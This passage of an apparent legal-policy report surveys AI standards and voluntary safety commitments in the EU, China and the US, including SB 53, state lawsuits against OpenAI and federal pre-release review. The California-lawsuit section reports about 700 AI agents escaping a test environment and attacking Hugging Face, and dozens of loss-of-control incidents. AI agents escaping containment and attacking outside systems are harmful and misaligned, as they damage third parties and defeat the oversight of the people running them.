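The legal effect of EN 18286 is also less certain than it seems. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which do not include Article 17. The 2026 amendment left this wording alone but added a sentence to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption of conformity with the part of the Act containing Article 17. The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption covers Article 17, and a court would probably agree, but a provider that relies on the standard still depends partly on that assumption.

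There are no cited standards for the requirements on the systems themselves. The first request, from May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed after reporting significant delays in September 2024. The second request, issued on 23 June 2025, gave them until 31 August, and they missed that too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that everything except EN 18286 was still under development.

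The committee's total output can be a misleading measure of its progress. Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which is among the ten subjects the Commission requested.

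If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, and the Commission again needs three months to review and cite them, companies could rely on them from about spring 2027, some eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it if any drafts are delayed further.

For general-purpose AI models, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026, so the Code will probably keep its role for several years.

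### How the delay changed the Act

The delay led the EU to amend the Act in July 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and a year later to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In recital 40, the legislators cited the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the slow creation of national authorities, and added that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in companies' costs.

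Parliament and the Council postponed legal duties partly because a private committee had not finished its standards, and partly because member states had not set up their authorities. Providers can legally comply with Articles 9 to 15 without using a standard, but the legislators concluded that too many companies would struggle to do so. This is strong evidence that they expected most companies to depend on the standards in practice.

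Under the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, the duties would have started to apply a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if confirmation took too long. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway unless the legislators change the law a second time.

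The postponement will also leave some systems exempt after 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties take effect, unless their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39, selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first applicant-ranking system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Each month of delay adds more exempt systems, although software changes often enough that many will probably lose the exemption.

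The amendment also moved the AI rules for machinery into the EU's separate machinery regulation, which the Commission must now supplement. According to Recital 42, until dedicated machinery standards exist, manufacturers should be able to use the AI Act's standards to claim a presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation as well.

### Two judgments on what a harmonised standard is

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in 2016. The case began when an Irish builder used crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt in a Dublin youth centre. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The contract dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that put a European harmonised standard into effect, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice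 could interpret the European standard.

The Court held that it could. A private body had drafted the standard, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published a reference to it. It had those effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways. But the Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for its purpose. Likewise, an employer whose applicant-ranking software was useless could sue the seller for breach of contract, even if the seller had followed every AI standard.

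The judgment changed how the Commission works. It told the Ombudsman that it had since issued new guidance for its officials, strengthened its oversight of drafting, and moved citations from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. It accepts that it must carry out the "detailed monitoring" the Court described. It also maintains that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. The two positions are compatible in principle, but law and technical content are hard to separate in AI standards. For example, whether a hiring tool's accuracy tests should cover older applicants is partly a technical question and partly one about fundamental rights.

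National standards bodies normally sell harmonised standards, but if these standards are part of EU law, people should arguably be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from products. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

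The Court's reasoning also shows how a voluntary text can become binding in practice. The Court observed that companies are generally free not to follow a harmonised standard, but that the cost and administrative difficulty of proving compliance another way can make that choice hard or even impossible.

The Court ruled on access to documents and did not decide whether harmonised standards are protected by copyright. The Commission has since accepted that people may request these standards, in an October 2024 decision on standards for medical devices (European Commission, 2024) and in a similar recital in its 2025 request for AI standards. The right covers only documents that the Commission holds, which limits its use while a standard is in preparation. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the agendas and minutes of a JTC 21 working group, the Commission replied that it did not receive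 them directly.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose texts CEN and CENELEC often adopt as European standards, sued the Commission in the General Court in December 2024 (case T-631/24). They have a financial interest in the case because free access to a European version of an ISO standard makes the original harder to sell. The dispute matters for AI because the Commission's request lets CEN and CENELEC base AI standards on ISO and IEC texts that are compatible with the Act. If ISO and IEC stopped sharing their texts, JTC 21 would have to write more of its own, and it is already behind schedule.

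### China's recommended standard for generative AI

China has a different model, in which companies must use a standard in a compulsory procedure even though it has no formal legal force. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, but it does not mention any technical standard.

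In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued TC260-003, which lists basic security requirements for generative AI services. It instructs providers to assess themselves against these requirements and submit the report when they file. A provider must not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The risks to test for include discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of "core socialist values".

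TC260-003 is a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended. Under Article 2 of China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to use recommended ones. The government chose to make its standard on labelling AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) mandatory, but not the security requirements in GB/T 45654-2025.

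Failing to meet GB/T 45654 is therefore not in itself illegal. But providers covered by Article 17 must file, and officials expect their assessment reports to follow the standard, so it is binding on them in practice. It has much less effect on companies that use generative AI only internally, because the Interim Measures do not cover them.

The European and Chinese systems differ most in what a company gains by following the standard. In the EU, a company that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees must show why. Neither the Interim Measures nor the Standardization Law gives a Chinese provider a comparable right to have its filing accepted, so a provider could pass every test in the standard and still have to satisfy officials. It does, however, know in advance which percentages it has to reach. The Chinese standard can set such thresholds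 because it covers one type of service and mostly one type of risk, harmful content, whereas JTC 21 has to write standards that suit both hiring software and medical devices.

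## When can a company be held to a voluntary safety promise?

The United States has no federal statute on AI safety that could give voluntary texts legal force as the EU AI Act does. The federal government has mostly asked companies for public promises. Whether anyone can enforce those promises depends on consumer law and, since January 2026, on a California statute.

### The 2023 White House commitments

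In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

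The White House attached no penalty to breaking the commitments and appointed nobody to check compliance. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September text instead set the threshold at the company's own best model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not rescind the commitments.

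In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

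The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13 per cent). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies whose models don't generate audio or images received full marks.

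These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company that protected its weights well could have good security reasons for not describing how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since a company earned the same point for a practice it already had. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, often because the commitments were vague. A court would have similar trouble deciding whether a company had broken them.

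### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it has to show to prove deception:

- A company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
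- Consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been misled.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

The FTC has used this test to enforce privacy policies, although no general federal law required companies to publish one. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, it accused the web host GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used people's personal information. In 2011 it accused Facebook of giving apps access to information that users thought they had restricted to friends. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

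As the Facebook case suggests, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from using its main court procedure to recover consumers' money.

AI safety pledges are harder to enforce in this way than privacy policies. Some are specific enough to be proved false, such as a claim that an outside auditor checks a company's models when no auditor exists. But a promise to advance safety research is so vague that almost any company could claim to have kept it. The pledge must also be material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. People may choose a photo service partly because of who can see their photos, but few choose a chatbot because of how well its developer guards the model's weights. The FTC would have a better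 case if the customers were banks or hospitals that had asked about security before buying.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) gives two examples of FTC action on AI claims. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Air AI sold software it claimed could replace sales staff. Both cases concerned what a product could do or earn. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over a developer's safety pledge.

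States have their own consumer-protection laws, and many allow penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than other speech, so the state's false advertising laws could apply. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. An AI company that describes its safety practices in a blog post could face the same argument.

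### Two states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and argues that these statements misled consumers because the product is unreliable and has harmed vulnerable users. This is close to an ordinary advertising case, since OpenAI made the statements about a product to the people who use it.

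California's suit, filed on 16 November, depends more on what happened inside the company. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

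OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The two suits are the closest that regulators have come to enforcing an AI developer's safety assurances as promises to the public, but neither has produced a judgment on whether those assurances were deceptive. Bonta's best argument is probably about monitoring, because OpenAI said its monitoring was already in place. The gap between 80 and 27 incidents helps him only if people reasonably took 27 to be the total.

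Bonta also has subpoena power, which Wang and colleagues lacked. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He complains that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication separately, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta is also asking for an injunction. If the court grants one that requires particular safeguards,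 OpenAI will have a formally binding duty to maintain them.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

Four nonprofits also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bonta accuses OpenAI of calling its work safe when it was not, while the nonprofits rely on executives' statements that the technology is dangerous.

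Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites the company's warning, in its latest share-offering document, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits use these statements to show that the companies know the risks and carry on anyway. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking the law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems.

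The suit shows that voluntary statements can be used against a company even if they were all true. It does not ask a court to enforce a promise, because a warning does not commit anyone to stop.

The nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property, as private plaintiffs under this law have had to since 2004. They say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss, as long as the organisation had not spent the money on the lawsuit. Persuading a judge to halt a whole industry's research under a general statute will probably be much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), published the day after the filing, reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

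Lawyers may now advise executives to say less about the dangers of AI, but a company that sells shares to the public must still tell investors about material risks.

### From the Seoul commitments to state law

The federal government has not turned the 2023 commitments into law, but two states have made a later pledge law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, including thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs by the deadline, the next summit in February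 2025. A company that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made it compulsory from January 2026 for the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and secures its model weights. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

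SB 53 also avoids some of the difficulties of deception law, because the state does not have to show that a company's departure from its framework misled consumers or affected what they bought. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53, however, did not make the promise to stop at a threshold a general duty. It requires a company to describe how it sets and uses thresholds, but not to halt development when a model crosses one. That promise is enforceable in California only if the company has put it in its own framework. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

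New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will similarly require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had maximum penalties ten times as high and prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

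### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI then released the model without following that policy. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. According to Fortune, the state would not confirm or deny an investigation.

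The group's later allegations are easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which does not include loss of control.

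OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices match regulatory requirements. On this reading, the Frontier Governance Framework describes commitments that OpenAI meets elsewhere. But one of the four categories has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires developers releasing a new model to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

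The Midas Project made this case by comparing two public documents, without needing a subpoena. Such a comparison was rarely possible with the 2023 commitments.

Even if the group is right, the maximum penalty is small relative to OpenAI's value, which Florida's complaint puts at more than $850 billion. The maximum for three releases would be $3 million if each counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counted separately. Under the EU AI Act, the largest fines for model providers are a percentage of worldwide turnover. The group's claim does not appear to have led to a penalty under SB 53 so far.

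Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Much of the Act concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, and the attack caused no known injuries. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state therefore brought its biggest AI safety case under consumer and nuisance law much older than AI.

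OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that the rules companies follow under SB 53 are "totally up to them." A company that promises little is almost always in compliance. If OpenAI had never mentioned risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have accused it of leaving them out.

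Companies can also write exceptions into a framework, and a company that uses one is still following the framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

It is hard to tell how many companies have weakened their frameworks because of the law, since they also change them in response to competition and new technical evidence. The clearest precedent comes from the EU disinformation code. Democracy Reporting International found that platforms cut their commitments under the code by nearly a third before auditors began checking them.

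SB 53 limits how far companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less. It lists the subjects that a framework must cover, so a company cannot leave out model security, for example. It also requires companies to justify material changes publicly, which lets employees, customers and journalists see when a company weakens its commitments. These rules ensure that a framework exists and covers the required subjects, but they set no minimum level of safety. Companies with the most detailed frameworks therefore take on the most legal risk, which discourages them from being specific.

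### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the first White House commitments in 2023, are not among the signatories. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

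- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
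- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

This pledge is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments. An outsider could in principle find out whether a company has an external auditor or a board committee. But the pledge does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and it does not specify how strict the audit should be.

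Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The omission does not prevent the FTC from acting, but it suggests that Trump was not thinking of the agreement as a promise to consumers.

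Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the pledge a start, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Their praise is weak evidence, since the main alternative was regulation of their own companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the pledge a positive step in many ways but thought it left some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that self-regulation can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it.

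### How the Joint Commitment could become binding

Congress could write the four layers into a statute, as the signatories foresaw. Trump opposes such federal legislation, but Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. A statute would give the clearest result, because Congress could specify who audits the companies and what happens if they refuse.

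SB 53 could have an effect sooner. It requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it uses industry-consensus best practices and outside evaluators. If the signatories' meetings produce agreed audit standards, it will be awkward for signatories to leave them out of their frameworks. If a company's framework promises an annual external audit, California can penalise the company for skipping one. The company can avoid this by describing its audits in general terms, so it again has an incentive to promise less.

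Four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, already promised a similar division of responsibility when they signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code. If they abandoned these arrangements, they would also have to answer to the AI Office.

Deception law would apply if a signatory told customers or investors that it had carried out the four measures when it had not. Signing alone may not be enough for a deception claim, because the text sets out what companies should do and gives no deadline. The FTC may have little interest in pursuing such cases under this administration, but state attorneys general can sue without its permission, and California and Florida have already sued OpenAI under their own laws.

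The pledge could also matter in a negligence case. Someone harmed by a model could argue that a careful developer would have had an external auditor, and point out that six leading companies had agreed as much. American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The argument could work even against a developer that never signed, such as Amazon or Microsoft. It would be much weaker if the signatories had not set up the audits, because the plaintiff could then show only that companies had promised audits, which is not evidence of an industry practice.

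## Is US government review of frontier models before release voluntary in practice?

The Joint Commitment leaves companies to arrange their own checks. An executive order that Trump signed nearly four months earlier lets federal officials test the most capable models before release if the developer agrees, which it has no legal duty to do. But within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own models because officials asked it to. Critics on the left and the right now say the arrangement is effectively a licensing system.

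### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer cannot insist on seeing them.

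In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", with protection for trade secrets and against leaks;
- choose, together with officials, which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

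Some press reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and that the order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. If companies agree to the whole procedure, the government could control access to a model indefinitely. Just Security also notes that this depends on the companies' willing cooperation.

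Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats this as the end of an idea then circulating in Washington, an agency that would approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the benchmark provides the structure a mandatory system would need. Section 3 also doesn't stop officials from using powers they hold under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers.

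### The May draft and the earlier testing agreements

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft only the day before. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, each spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump then called off the signing and described the order as a "blocker". Some of his allies, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, had urged him to sign and to increase oversight, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

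The main change in the signed order was a shorter period of government access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority, so the scheme was voluntary on paper from the start.

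*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces government testing of unreleased models to 2024, when the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began to evaluate models under publicly announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

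Under the order, CAISI's parent agency helps to develop the benchmark, but the NSA director decides which models it covers. This moves the most important judgement from a civilian standards agency with public agreements to an intelligence agency with a classified test. CAISI continued its testing, but Tillipman also cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after Trump signed the order, that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they put the order into effect.

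### Three models restricted in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued a directive imposing controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The directive led to the suspension of both models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court brief by a nonprofit that is suing the government for records. Mythos 5 came back first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the Bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy does not explain what, if anything, Anthropic had to change in the meantime.

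The Bureau relied on its existing legal authority over exports, which Protect Democracy claims it had never used for a comparable purpose. The executive order was ten days old, and its framework did not yet exist.

The government issued no public order to OpenAI. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation: "At their [the government's] request, we are starting with a limited preview". It also quotes a post in which Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

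According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these users themselves, through early-access programmes for cybersecurity. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. That may be true of formal approvals, since nobody has produced one for GPT-5.6, but it is harder to reconcile with the request that OpenAI described publicly, or with a company waiting 12 days for a go-ahead.

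In both cases officials delayed or narrowed access for less than three weeks. Both restrictions came before the framework was ready, so they are evidence of how officials behaved without rules and only indirect evidence of how the framework works. On 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the pattern as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

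Officials finished the framework around 1 August, the order's deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that on 4 August the administration previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials told the firms that they would not publish it but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

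Outsiders' information comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that covered models are closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Protect Democracy's summary of the press reports adds that the model stays in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with a log of everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and the company must restrict its own employees' access.

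If these reports are right, the framework differs from the order in ways that matter to companies. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The order also has no provision for limiting a developer's use of its own model. Such a limit could hurt a company whose engineers rely on its newest models every day.

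The order does not distinguish between closed and open models, but the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Security does not obviously explain the exemption, because a check before release would be more useful for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. According to Mitchell, officials told industry representatives on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

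CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Requests to publish it

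On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the evaluation framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, arguing that the administration had disclosed none of the three (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. They were almost entirely redacted, but showed that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy's lead lawyer expected to agree a schedule for further documents.

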